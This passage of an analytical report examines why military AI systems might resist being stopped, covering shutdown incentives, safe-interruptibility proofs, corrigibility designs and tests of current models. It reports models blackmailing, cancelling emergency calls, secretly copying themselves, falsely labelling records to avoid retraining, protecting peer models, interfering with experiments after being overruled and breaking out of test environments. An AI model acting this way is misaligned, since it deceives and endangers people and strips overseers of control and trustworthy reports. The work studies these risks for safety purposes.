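- Capture gains more than it costs.

The simple threshold also assumes that the goal's maximum gain is as large as the population's total welfare. For a system with a modest effect on welfare, the penalty may be large enough.

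Changing the conditions can remove the effect. The goal could treat the overseers' autonomy as a constraint, which would rule out manipulating even one of them, whatever the gain. It could also count the loss of effective control over the system as a harm to everyone the system governs, so that the harm would fall on all 10 million people and not only on the few overseers. Giving special weight to the worst-off could work similarly. A system that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes also loses something by silencing them, and this loss doesn't shrink as the population grows.

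Sharing the override more widely would also help, but military secrecy and the need for fast decisions keep the number of overseers small. If officers from an allied country ran the border system, they would not belong to the protected population, so the goal would include no penalty for capturing them.

Clark also gave eight current models the premises in neutral wording to test whether they could work out the basic incentive. In 60 of 79 answers, they concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. This shows that the reasoning is easy to reproduce, but not what the models would do. Clark accepts that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and that present evidence is against the conjecture that training usually produces settled goals. A system that rarely gives its overseers reason to intervene also has little to gain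 from capturing them.

### Whether advanced AI tends towards military means

In the cases so far, people gave a system a military task, and protective sub-goals followed from it. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger make the converse claim that an advanced AI with some other goal, even a benevolent one, would tend to acquire military means.

Their argument applies to an AI that has its own long-term existence as a sub-goal, or whose goals have no limits in space or time or at least cover the whole Earth. Such goals will conflict with those of people, states and other AI systems. To win, the AI needs weapons or other instruments that give it power over its rivals. Its list of enemies starts with its owners and creators, because they can turn it off, and ends with hypothetical rivals, including aliens. Since the AI can always imagine another rival,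 it might never disarm.

Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly enough to include any instrument that can change an opponent's will without negotiation. This covers hacking and disinformation as well as missiles, which makes their claim about militarisation easier to satisfy. They also exclude any AI without a sub-goal of world domination, because they think its effect on events would probably be small, and this removes many of the likely counterexamples. Their historical cases are Christian empires and the Soviet Union, but we can't tell from a list of movements that armed themselves how many others did not.

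They consider the objection that a very intelligent AI would foresee how militarisation could distort its aims and would therefore limit its own militarisation. They reply that this works only if the AI has no rivals, and point out that people foresaw the dangers of the nuclear arms race and still failed to stop it. The reply is fair, but they also cite a model in which rational agents trade and cooperate as long as they gain more from it than from force. In that model, whether an AI arms itself depends on the balance of power, so militarisation would be a risk in some conditions rather than a general tendency.

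Most of the argument doesn't apply to the border system, because it already has weapons and its mandate covers a limited area. The point about never disarming does apply, because a planner can always imagine a more dangerous neighbour than the one offering a ceasefire. So does Turchin and Denkenberger's warning that a strategic AI might advise its commanders "to strike first now or lose forever". But they also argue that in the early stages an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage over one that has to fight them. If so, a military system would have a practical reason to cooperate with its commanders, at least for a time.

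### What weakens the incentive

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three cases in which staying in operation isn't useful to a system: the task is complete, another system can take over, or the criterion for success favours authorised interruption. A defence mandate can be written to allow for each of them.

*Replacement defenders* help only if the system's score counts what they do. Suppose two batteries can each stop 90 out of 100 attackers. If the first battery's planner is scored on how many attackers get through, handing over to the second doesn't change its score. If it is scored only on its own interceptions, handing over lowers its score by 90, even though the town is just as safe. An army that grades each battery on its own results could easily create the second kind of score by accident. The two batteries also need to fail independently, since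 a replacement that the same jammer can disable is much less useful.

*Limited missions* give the task an end. If the mandate is to protect an airport until a summit closes on Sunday, switching the system off on Monday doesn't interfere with its goal. Before Sunday, however, the deadline may make the system more likely to escalate. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 was largely passive in games without a deadline and won none of them. With a deadline it won 75 percent, and it was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat as time ran out. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, won all of its open-ended games but only 33 percent of those with deadlines. If attacks after Sunday still count toward the system's score, it may also have a reason to argue for extending the mission.

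*Obedience to lawful authority* can be part of the mandate itself. If the task is to protect the border as the lawful government directs, then standing down for the ceasefire fulfils the mandate, and the planner has no loss to weigh against the order. But Clark notes that a system whose goal includes obeying people will also carry out their mistaken orders. The word "lawful" creates another difficulty, because a system that judges for itself whether an order is lawful has a new reason to ignore orders, while one that obeys anyone with a valid key will also obey the leaders of a coup.

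Engineers would still have to build this wording into the planner's score.

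## Resistance learned in training, and what tests of current models show

A planner can resist a stop only if it predicts the stop, but software that learns from rewards can come to resist without that prediction. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually becomes more likely to choose the ones that brought higher rewards. The reward doesn't show why an action scored low. If the crew's interventions tend to lower the reward, the software may learn to avoid the crew.

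### Learning to avoid interruption

Suppose the army adds a patrol drone to the border system and lets its software learn where to fly. Patrolling sector A earns 10 points, but friendly helicopters use that sector, so the crew calls the drone home on half its flights there, and those flights earn nothing. Patrolling sector B, which is quieter, earns 7 points and is never interrupted. If the software counts the interrupted flights, sector A averages 5 points and the drone stops going there, even when the helicopters are away and the crew wants it to. With these rewards, the drone abandons sector A once the crew interrupts more than 30 percent of its flights there.

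The same averaging can lead the drone to learn something closer to resistance. Say it can also patrol sector A from behind a ridge, where the view is slightly worse and the crew's radio seldom reaches. A flight there might earn 9 and end early only one time in 20, for an average of 8.55. The drone would learn to patrol where the crew can seldom call it back, even though its software doesn't represent the crew or being switched off.

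*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), the standard analysis, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Going outside therefore earns an average of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in. The designers chose the right rewards, but the interventions changed the task the robot was learning.

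Orseau and Armstrong warn that the obvious fix, deleting the interrupted flights from the training data, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For instance, if the crew calls the drone home only when it gets close to a helicopter, the remaining data will show a sector with no helicopters.

They propose instead that a stop order should change the drone's behaviour directly, so that it flies home as though it had chosen to. The learning rule should then ignore whatever the order forced the drone to do. One common rule, Q-learning, already works this way. It keeps an estimate *Q* of what each action is worth in each situation, and updates it after every step:

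*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action taken, *r* the reward and *s*′ the situation that follows. The number *α* sets how fast new experience replaces old, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. The term max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action available next, whether or not the drone takes it. Another rule, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the drone actually takes next.

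The difference affects how each algorithm values a flight to sector A. Flying out earns nothing in itself. On arrival the drone can patrol for a reward of 10 or go home for 0, and on half the flights a stop order makes it go home. If later rewards count in full, Q-learning gives the trip a value of 10, because patrolling is the best action available on arrival. Sarsa averages 10 and 0 to get 5, so a drone trained with it chooses sector B. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, which replaces any action forced by a stop order with the one the drone's own policy would have picked. This brings the value back to 10.

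"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learner as safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property, and that even an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment can have it. A capable learner therefore doesn't have to learn to resist interruption.

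Some of the proof's conditions would be awkward on a real border. The drone has to keep exploring, so while it learns it must sometimes disregard a stop order. Under one schedule the proof allows, after a million time steps the drone would still disregard a pressed stop button on about 7 percent of steps. Engineers could choose a lower share, which would slow learning, or train the drone in simulation. The protection also covers only stops that arrive through the channel the designers built. If a technician stops the drone by removing its battery, the software just records a flight that earned no reward.

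A system that assumes nobody will interrupt it also doesn't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a scheduled stop, where operators would want the agent to put its work in order first. For example, a battery due to stand down at noon should hand its tracks to a neighbour shortly before, but it has no reason to if it expects to run forever. When several systems learn together, interruptions can also change the joint behaviour they learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the analysis to that case.

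The largest gap concerns the training methods in use today. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every learning algorithm could easily be made safe in this way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change is sometimes enough. These methods directly adjust a network to favour behaviour that scored well, and developers use them to train large language models. If interrupted jobs score zero in such training, a model could learn to avoid interruption much as the drone did.

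### Goals that fit the training equally well

If a crew rarely interrupts a system in training, the interruptions do little to bias what it learns. But the system then has little experience of stop orders, and nobody can be sure how it will respond to one in an unfamiliar situation.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, analyse this using the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal for which the system's behaviour in training was the best possible. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

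Exercises could leave the same ambiguity about when to stop. If the crew always ordered a stand-down only after the last simulated attacker had gone, a system that learned to stop when ordered would score the same as one that learned to stop when no attackers remained. The two would first behave differently when the crew ordered a stand-down with attackers still present, for example because a ceasefire had begun during a raid.

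Krakovna and Kramar prove that in certain new situations, most goals compatible with a system's training favour avoiding shutdown. The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a goal gives 10 points for being shut down and 2 points for each visit to some repeatable condition, such as watching the north. Shutdown happens once, but the system can return to watching many times, which we can assume is worth three visits after discounting. Shutdown therefore wins by 10 to 6. Swapping the rewards gives shutdown 2 points and watching 30, so the system avoids shutdown. Neither condition came up in training, so both goals fit the training equally well. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours avoiding it. If there are nine such repeatable conditions, it has nine counterparts, and at least 90 percent of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

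The 90 percent figure is a forecast only if training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal, the assumption Thorstad disputed with his albino snake example. The theorem also assumes that the system can't get from the new situation back to any situation it met in training, which is at least as doubtful for a border system. A ceasefire wouldn't prevent such a return, since the same radars could go on watching the same hills. Clark adds that the theorem assumes training instils some goal, and considers it an open question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

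The compatible set is still a useful idea for planning exercises. Drills in which the stop order arrives during a simulated raid would rule out "stop when the sky is clear", but not "stop when told, unless the attackers are real", because no drill has real attackers.

Training can also have effects that are hard to predict from the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for datasets of ordinary-looking examples that change a language model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They found 6,575 such datasets covering eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. A typical dataset contained only about 150 questions and answers. When machine-learning researchers read 64 datasets and tried to predict a behaviour each would induce, they were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing.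 A leading language model was right in 86 percent.

Ye and colleagues went looking for such data, so their count doesn't measure how often it turns up by accident. But they do cite an accidental case, in which business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after release. A contractor who trains a language model on maintenance manuals for a command post would therefore have reason to test afterwards how the model responds to stop orders, even if the manuals never mention them.

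### The shutdown script

Schlatter and colleagues tested whether language models tamper with a shutdown that would interrupt their work. Thorstad summarises the results and calls the study the most comprehensive of its kind. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

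Schlatter and colleagues then made the instructions clearer. Telling the models to comply with a shutdown request cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67 percent of the time when also told to comply even if this interfered with the task. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 still resisted 2 percent of the time.

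Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were simply unsure which instruction took priority, because the same user had asked them to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown. They built a similar test and read the written reasoning of their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it didn't comply, it typically wrote that it needed to finish the maths or save its progress. The team then told the models that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that they should accept it by continuing to use the command. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all of theirs. All three also complied every time when the shutdown came after the last problem.

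In a further version, the message said that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and compliance stayed at 100 percent. The models had already complied every time without a reason, so this result can't support Thorstad's view that giving reasons for a shutdown helps. It is better evidence against a drive to survive, because such a drive should have appeared in this version if it appeared in any.

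Ambiguity and instrumental reasoning can both contribute to this resistance, however. A model that avoids a shutdown to finish its maths is treating the shutdown as a loss to its task, just as the planner with the slow relay did. The DeepMind experiment showed that a clear instruction could outweigh that loss, at least when the loss was a few maths answers. Armed forces can write such an instruction too, but the task and the stop order will conflict most sharply in the middle of a raid, which no maths test reproduces.

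Thorstad has other reasons for caution. The study covers one task, in which resistance did no significant harm, and after the clearer instructions most of the remaining resistance came from a single model, Grok 4. These points are a fair reply to people who infer a catastrophe from the study, but a defence ministry has the narrower concern of whether the model it is buying behaves like Grok 4.

Small failure rates also add up across many copies. If 50 launch sites each run a copy of a model, and each copy has an independent 2 percent chance of ignoring a stop order, the chance that at least one site stays armed is 64 percent. Even 1,000 runs without a failure can't exclude a true rate of about 0.3 percent, which would leave a 14 percent chance of at least one failure across the 50 sites. The failure rates of newer models in the ShutdownMod tests were not low enough to remove this problem.

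### A goal of serving American interests

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a set of tests called Agentic Misalignment. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm, where they could send messages without approval. In some versions the instructions gave the model a national goal, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment* as "Your primary goal is to serve American interests". The model then received information that the company's leaders had a different agenda.

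This test is the closest of these to a defence mandate, because the model has a standing goal of serving a country and the people in charge of it change course, as the government did with its ceasefire.

In one test, models could send secret company plans to a competitor that seemed to share their goal. According to The Decoder, every model leaked plans in at least some runs, even when nothing threatened it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest rate, at 4 percent. Self-preservation can't explain the leaks that happened without a threat. In those cases, the models were acting for the goal in their instructions, against the employer who had deployed them.

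A more extreme test combined the national goal with a threat of replacement. The executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Anthropic ran the test 100 times on each of ten models. It excluded any model that cancelled the call in more than 1 percent of runs where the scenario gave the model no reason to let the executive die, so general carelessness can't explain the results. The table shows the results alongside rates from a separate test, in which the model could blackmail an engineer or executive to avoid being replaced.

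| Model | Blackmail | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Of the other four models in the lethal test, Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the call in 93 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22 percent, GPT-4.5 in 7 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest blackmail rate in the table and the highest rate of cancelling the call. A good result in one test of loyalty was a poor guide to the result in the next, so a single test is a poor basis for approving a model for military use.

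*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that their scenarios forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and that the lethal setup was "extremely contrived". The researchers also placed the important facts close together, which may have prompted the models to use them all. They knew of no cases of the harmful behaviour in real use. Instructions such as not to jeopardise human safety reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

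Little of this applies to software that assigns interceptors, because it doesn't read email and can't blackmail anyone. It applies more to a language model that advises the commander, which would read messages, draft reports and perhaps learn who wanted to replace it.

### What the successors do

All those models are now out of date. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain what Anthropic changed afterwards and trace the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. The Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any examples of a model acting through software tools. They think the model in the blackmail test treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. One clue is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude.

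They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate dropped to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well, although these conversations were quite unlike the tests.

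Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to near zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. A border system trained on the same stop drills that its buyers use for acceptance could have a similar fault and still pass, and the buyers would have lost their best means of finding it.

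Recognising a test can also improve a model's score. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 percent. That is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96 percent, so most of the improvement seems to be real. For a defence system, though, the remaining 7 percent is a reminder that no drill can rule out the goal of obeying unless the attackers are real.

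Lynch and colleagues also ran new simulations with 2026 models from several developers. In one, the project lead had overruled an AI research agent's objection to a planned experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro still interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Among the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. The rest sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often, in 13 of 20 runs. A commander can reverse open disobedience, but if a system disobeys secretly, the commander will believe it has carried out the order.

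One transcript shows a current model resisting shutdown despite an explicit instruction. Gemini was working as an agent on software projects and had been told to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to wind up its work, Gemini copied its memory files to a public site. It removed the copy when the operator told it to, then secretly made another. It wrote that it would be "proactive about my own continuity". This behaviour is hard to explain as an attempt to finish a task. However, Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and do not report how often this one occurred, so the transcript shows only that it can happen.

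They also found a modern version of what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. A model acting as judge read records in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and had to label each record compliant or non-compliant. When the instructions said that developers would use the truthful label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview, as judge, gave the false label in 85.6 percent of calls. When the instructions said that the false label would have that effect, the rate fell to 16.7 percent. With a stricter definition of compliance, it gave the false label in only 6.7 percent of calls, but mostly declined to label the records.

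Models from other developers gave false labels much less often, though Lynch and colleagues had chosen records that touched on values Claude models hold. The judge tried to influence which values future models would have, even though its own survival was not at stake and it had no weapon. An army that used one model to report on another's obedience should expect the reports to be least reliable when they lead to retraining.

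### Models that protect other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models may also interfere with the shutdown of another model. In the tests, which Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a model at a fictional AI company had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this, but all seven models tested did so at significant rates. They inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. The abstract of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports the same result for an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5.

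In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Some models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 percent of trials when alone and in 31 percent when a second model was present.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, openly declined to do work that would end in another model's shutdown and called that work unethical. This was refusal rather than resistance, though in some runs it went further and tried to talk the user out of the shutdown.

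Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team did not understand the mechanism. The team's possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real preference for preservation.

Kahn contrasts this with a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, which found that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage stemmed largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. The risk dropped to almost nothing without such language, and the DeepMind team noted that companies hardly ever use it. Song said her team's prompts did not contain such language, so this explanation doesn't seem to cover her results. The DeepMind finding is less reassuring for a defence system than for one used in an office, because military orders often stress the goal, as they did in Colijn and Podar's recall scenario.

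For the border system, the practical risk is in maintenance, where one language model might check the health of another and recommend when to take it offline. If the checker inflates the other model's scores, the crew keeps a faulty system running and never learns that it should have given a stop order. A conventional program that counts missed tracks would avoid this particular problem, because nothing in it represents another model to protect.

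### Agents that went past their limits

These experiments used invented companies and maths problems, and none gave a model control of a moving machine or a weapon. Unwanted behaviour appears to be much rarer in real use. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, cites a British think tank that examined 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. It found 698 cases (about 0.4 percent) in which an AI system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. These cases include misbehaviour of every kind, so resistance to a stop order can account for only some of them.

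In 2026 some AI agents did real damage during cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of one test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. In September Anthropic published its assessment of incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. The models had been instructed to carry out an attack in what they were told was a simulation, and they gave too little weight to signs that it was real.

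In both investigations, the agents pursued an assigned job beyond the limits their developers had intended, and neither investigation points to self-preservation. According to METR, the OpenAI agents were seeking information about their score. In Anthropic's incidents, each model acted alone, none tried to hide what it had done, and in some cases the model tried to stop the task. Software defending a border could also exceed its intended limits, without anyone giving a stop order, if it kept extending the area it defended because attackers kept coming from further away.

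Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Armed forces can't take the same reassurance, because they would deploy such a system to attack things. The confusion about what was real is also more dangerous in a weapon. Air-defence crews train constantly on simulated raids, and a system that has fired thousands of simulated interceptors could mistake a real airliner for part of an exercise.

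## Designs meant to keep a defence system stoppable

If a system mistakes an airliner for part of an exercise, the crew has to be able to stop it at once. Neither training nor testing can yet guarantee this, so some researchers have looked for designs that would give a system no reason to resist being stopped. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out what such a system must do and showed why several obvious designs fail.

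### Four requirements

They ask four things of a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its operators' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a stop button, or at least reports the fault.
- It keeps its operators able to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems.

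The third requirement would make a planner alert the crew if it found its backup relay dropping stop orders. The fourth would require that a launcher still obey stop orders after the border system installed new software on it.

Designers also have to define what counts as stopping. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that is halfway through constructing a building when somebody presses its shutdown button. If it lets go of all its heavy equipment at once, it may endanger people nearby. An air-defence system may have interceptors in the air when the crew switches it off. If it stops guiding them, they may land on a village, but if it guides them to their targets, it is still fighting after the order to stop.

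Soares and colleagues reject adding a penalty for each kind of resistance to being stopped, because the system would look for loopholes, as Hamilton's imaginary drone did. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

### Why paying a system to stop goes wrong

Another simple design rewards the system for shutting down when the button is pressed. Suppose the border planner earns one point per attacker stopped and expects 100 points from a full night. If the crew stops it and it shuts down, it gets a fixed reward *R* instead. As before, the chance of a stop is 0.3, and using the slow relay cuts that to 0.05 but loses the planner five points. The planner expects 70 + 0.3*R* points if it leaves the crew alone and 90 + 0.05*R* if it uses the relay, so it resists if *R* is below 80.

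The reward *R* can also be too high. Suppose the planner can give up five points to fake a fault, which raises the chance of a stop to 0.9. Faking the fault is then worth 5 + 0.9*R*, which is more than leaving the crew alone is worth once *R* is above about 108.

A reward of 100 avoids both problems, but only while the planner expects a score of about 100.

| Expected score without a stop | Leave the crew alone | Use the relay | Fake a fault |
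|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (enemy jams the radars) | 65 | 47.5 | 90 |
| 100 (ordinary night) | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 200 (large raid) | 170 | 190 | 105 |

The planner tries to get itself switched off when the enemy is jamming it, and resists being switched off in a large raid. It avoids manipulating the crew only while it expects to score between about 92 and 120 points, and that range narrows if manipulation gets easier. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that balancing the two rewards can work "for a single moment, but not much longer".

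Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, proposed a more careful version called *utility indifference*. It continually adjusts the reward for being stopped to match the score the system expects if it isn't stopped. The system then won't give up any reward to change its odds of being stopped, but Soares and colleagues found two flaws in their version.

A system whose goals have been adjusted so that it doesn't resist being stopped also won't give up anything to remain stoppable. If connecting a new launcher to the stop signal delayed its work by a second, it would leave the launcher unconnected, because the adjustment offsets whatever it would lose if something went wrong after a stop.

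The second flaw is that the system plans as though no stop will ever come. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But suppose the agent can build a small arm that presses its stop button on tails. It values this plan at 10 points, because it considers only the cases where it isn't stopped, and in all of those the coin has landed heads. A border planner with this flaw might arrange for the crew to stop it whenever a raid was going badly, even though the country would need it most then.

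Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the second flaw, but they consider the first harder to fix. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, later workshops with mathematicians produced no really good ideas, though the problem has received far less effort than string theory.

### The off-switch game

Some designs treat being stopped as a loss and compensate the system for it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats a stop as information about what the person wants. In its model, a robot's goal is to do what a person wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the off switch. If the person presses the switch when the plan would do harm and not otherwise, waiting is on average at least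 as good as the other two choices, and strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the border system is about to fire at a track. It estimates a 95 percent chance that the crew wants the launch, worth +10, and a 5 percent chance that the launch is a mistake, worth −10. Firing at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If the system asks first, a crew with sound judgment approves the good launches and stops the bad ones, so the expected value rises to 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 because the crew prevents the mistakes.

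If there is a probability *q* that an enemy holds the channel and always says stop, asking is worth 9.5(1 − *q*), which is more than 9 only while *q* is below 0.5/9.5, or about 5.3 percent. The enemy's answer contains no information about the track. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a robot learns nothing about its plan from a random power cut, such as one caused by lightning, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

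The threshold depends on how confident the system is.

| Estimated chance that the launch is right | Fire at once | Ask a sound crew | Asking is better while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1.0% |

A better radar would therefore make the system less likely to wait for the crew, unless the link also became more secure. Digital signatures help by lowering *q*.

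Operators make mistakes too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. If the border crew answers wrongly with probability *e*, whether the launch is right or wrong, asking is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it stops being worthwhile once *e* reaches 5 percent. Two problems that are each too small to make the system skip asking can do so together. With a 2 percent error rate and a 4 percent chance of an enemy on the line, asking is worth about 8.9, so the system fires without asking.

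Even a perfectly rational crew may not be enough if each side knows something the other doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which one the deletion code suits. The best strategy can then include acting without asking. An air-defence crew might know whether a friendly flight is out, while the system knows only how fast the track is moving. Say the four combinations are equally likely and a launch has these values:

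| | No friendly flight | Friendly flight out |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | +10 | +4 |
| Slow track | +2 | −10 |

If the system always asks the crew before firing, the crew approves only when no friendly flight is out, and the average is 3. If the system fires at fast tracks and asks only about slow ones, the average is 4. If it always asks but includes the track's speed with each request, the crew can make the same choices the system would, and the average is again 4 with the crew in charge.

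Designers could try to strengthen the incentive to wait by making the system less certain of its judgement than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the system less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An air-defence system chooses among many tracks and weapons, so the loss would be large. They also warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The border system has such a source because it can keep watching the track.

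Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose a system is unsure how the government weighs losing an airliner against missing an attacker, but is certain that nothing else matters. It will learn from the crew how to weigh those two risks, but it may still resist an order to stand down for a ceasefire, because its designers did not allow for the possibility that diplomacy matters.

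### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to remove the preference for running longer. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. His earlier theorem about interfering with the shutdown button doesn't apply to an agent that can't rank a shorter trajectory against a longer one. A border system built this way would rather stop 60 attackers than 50 in a six-hour watch. But it would have no preference between either of those and a twelve-hour watch, even one in which it stopped 500. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer watch if it were made even slightly better.

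When such an agent can choose for certain how long it runs, it picks a length at random and then does its best within that length. This randomness would be undesirable in an air-defence system. However, Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent is *neutral* when it can only change the odds of a stop, meaning it won't accept a worse result at every length to shift those odds. The slow relay lets attackers through whether the stop comes early or late, so a neutral planner would not use it, however large the raid. A fixed penalty for disobedience can't guarantee this, because a large enough raid outweighs the penalty.

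A neutral planner can still cut off the crew's stop orders by accident. If the relay were faster than the main link, the planner would use it for its speed, and the orders would get lost.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train this. The agent does the same small task 32 times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward shrinks when it repeats a length too often. In some of the tests, they multiplied the reward by 0.9 to the power *a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*, where *a* is how often the agent has already chosen that length, *i* is the current attempt's number and *k* is the number of lengths available. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one on its first two attempts, the multiplier on the third is 0.9 for the long one and about 1.11 for the short one. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy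 is to choose at random.

The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports new tests on four fairly small language models because the order of the answer options had influenced some earlier results. After training, the models chose between lengths almost at random but still picked the better piece of work at each length nearly every time.

A harder test measured whether the models would sacrifice some quality in their work to delay a shutdown. In one example, a model writing a legal brief has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, when the brief would score 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, when it would score 9. The model can spend time on a script that lowers the chance of an early shutdown to 25 percent, but the scores drop to 1 and 7. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral agent should decline it because the brief is worse whether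 the shutdown comes early or late. The table shows how often models took offers like this after ordinary training and after the new training. In the low-gain test, the offer raised the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary / new | Low-gain test, ordinary / new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% / 67.7% | 70.9% / 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% / 93.4% | 90.7% / 73.4% |
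| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% / 66.2% | 75.7% / 48.3% |
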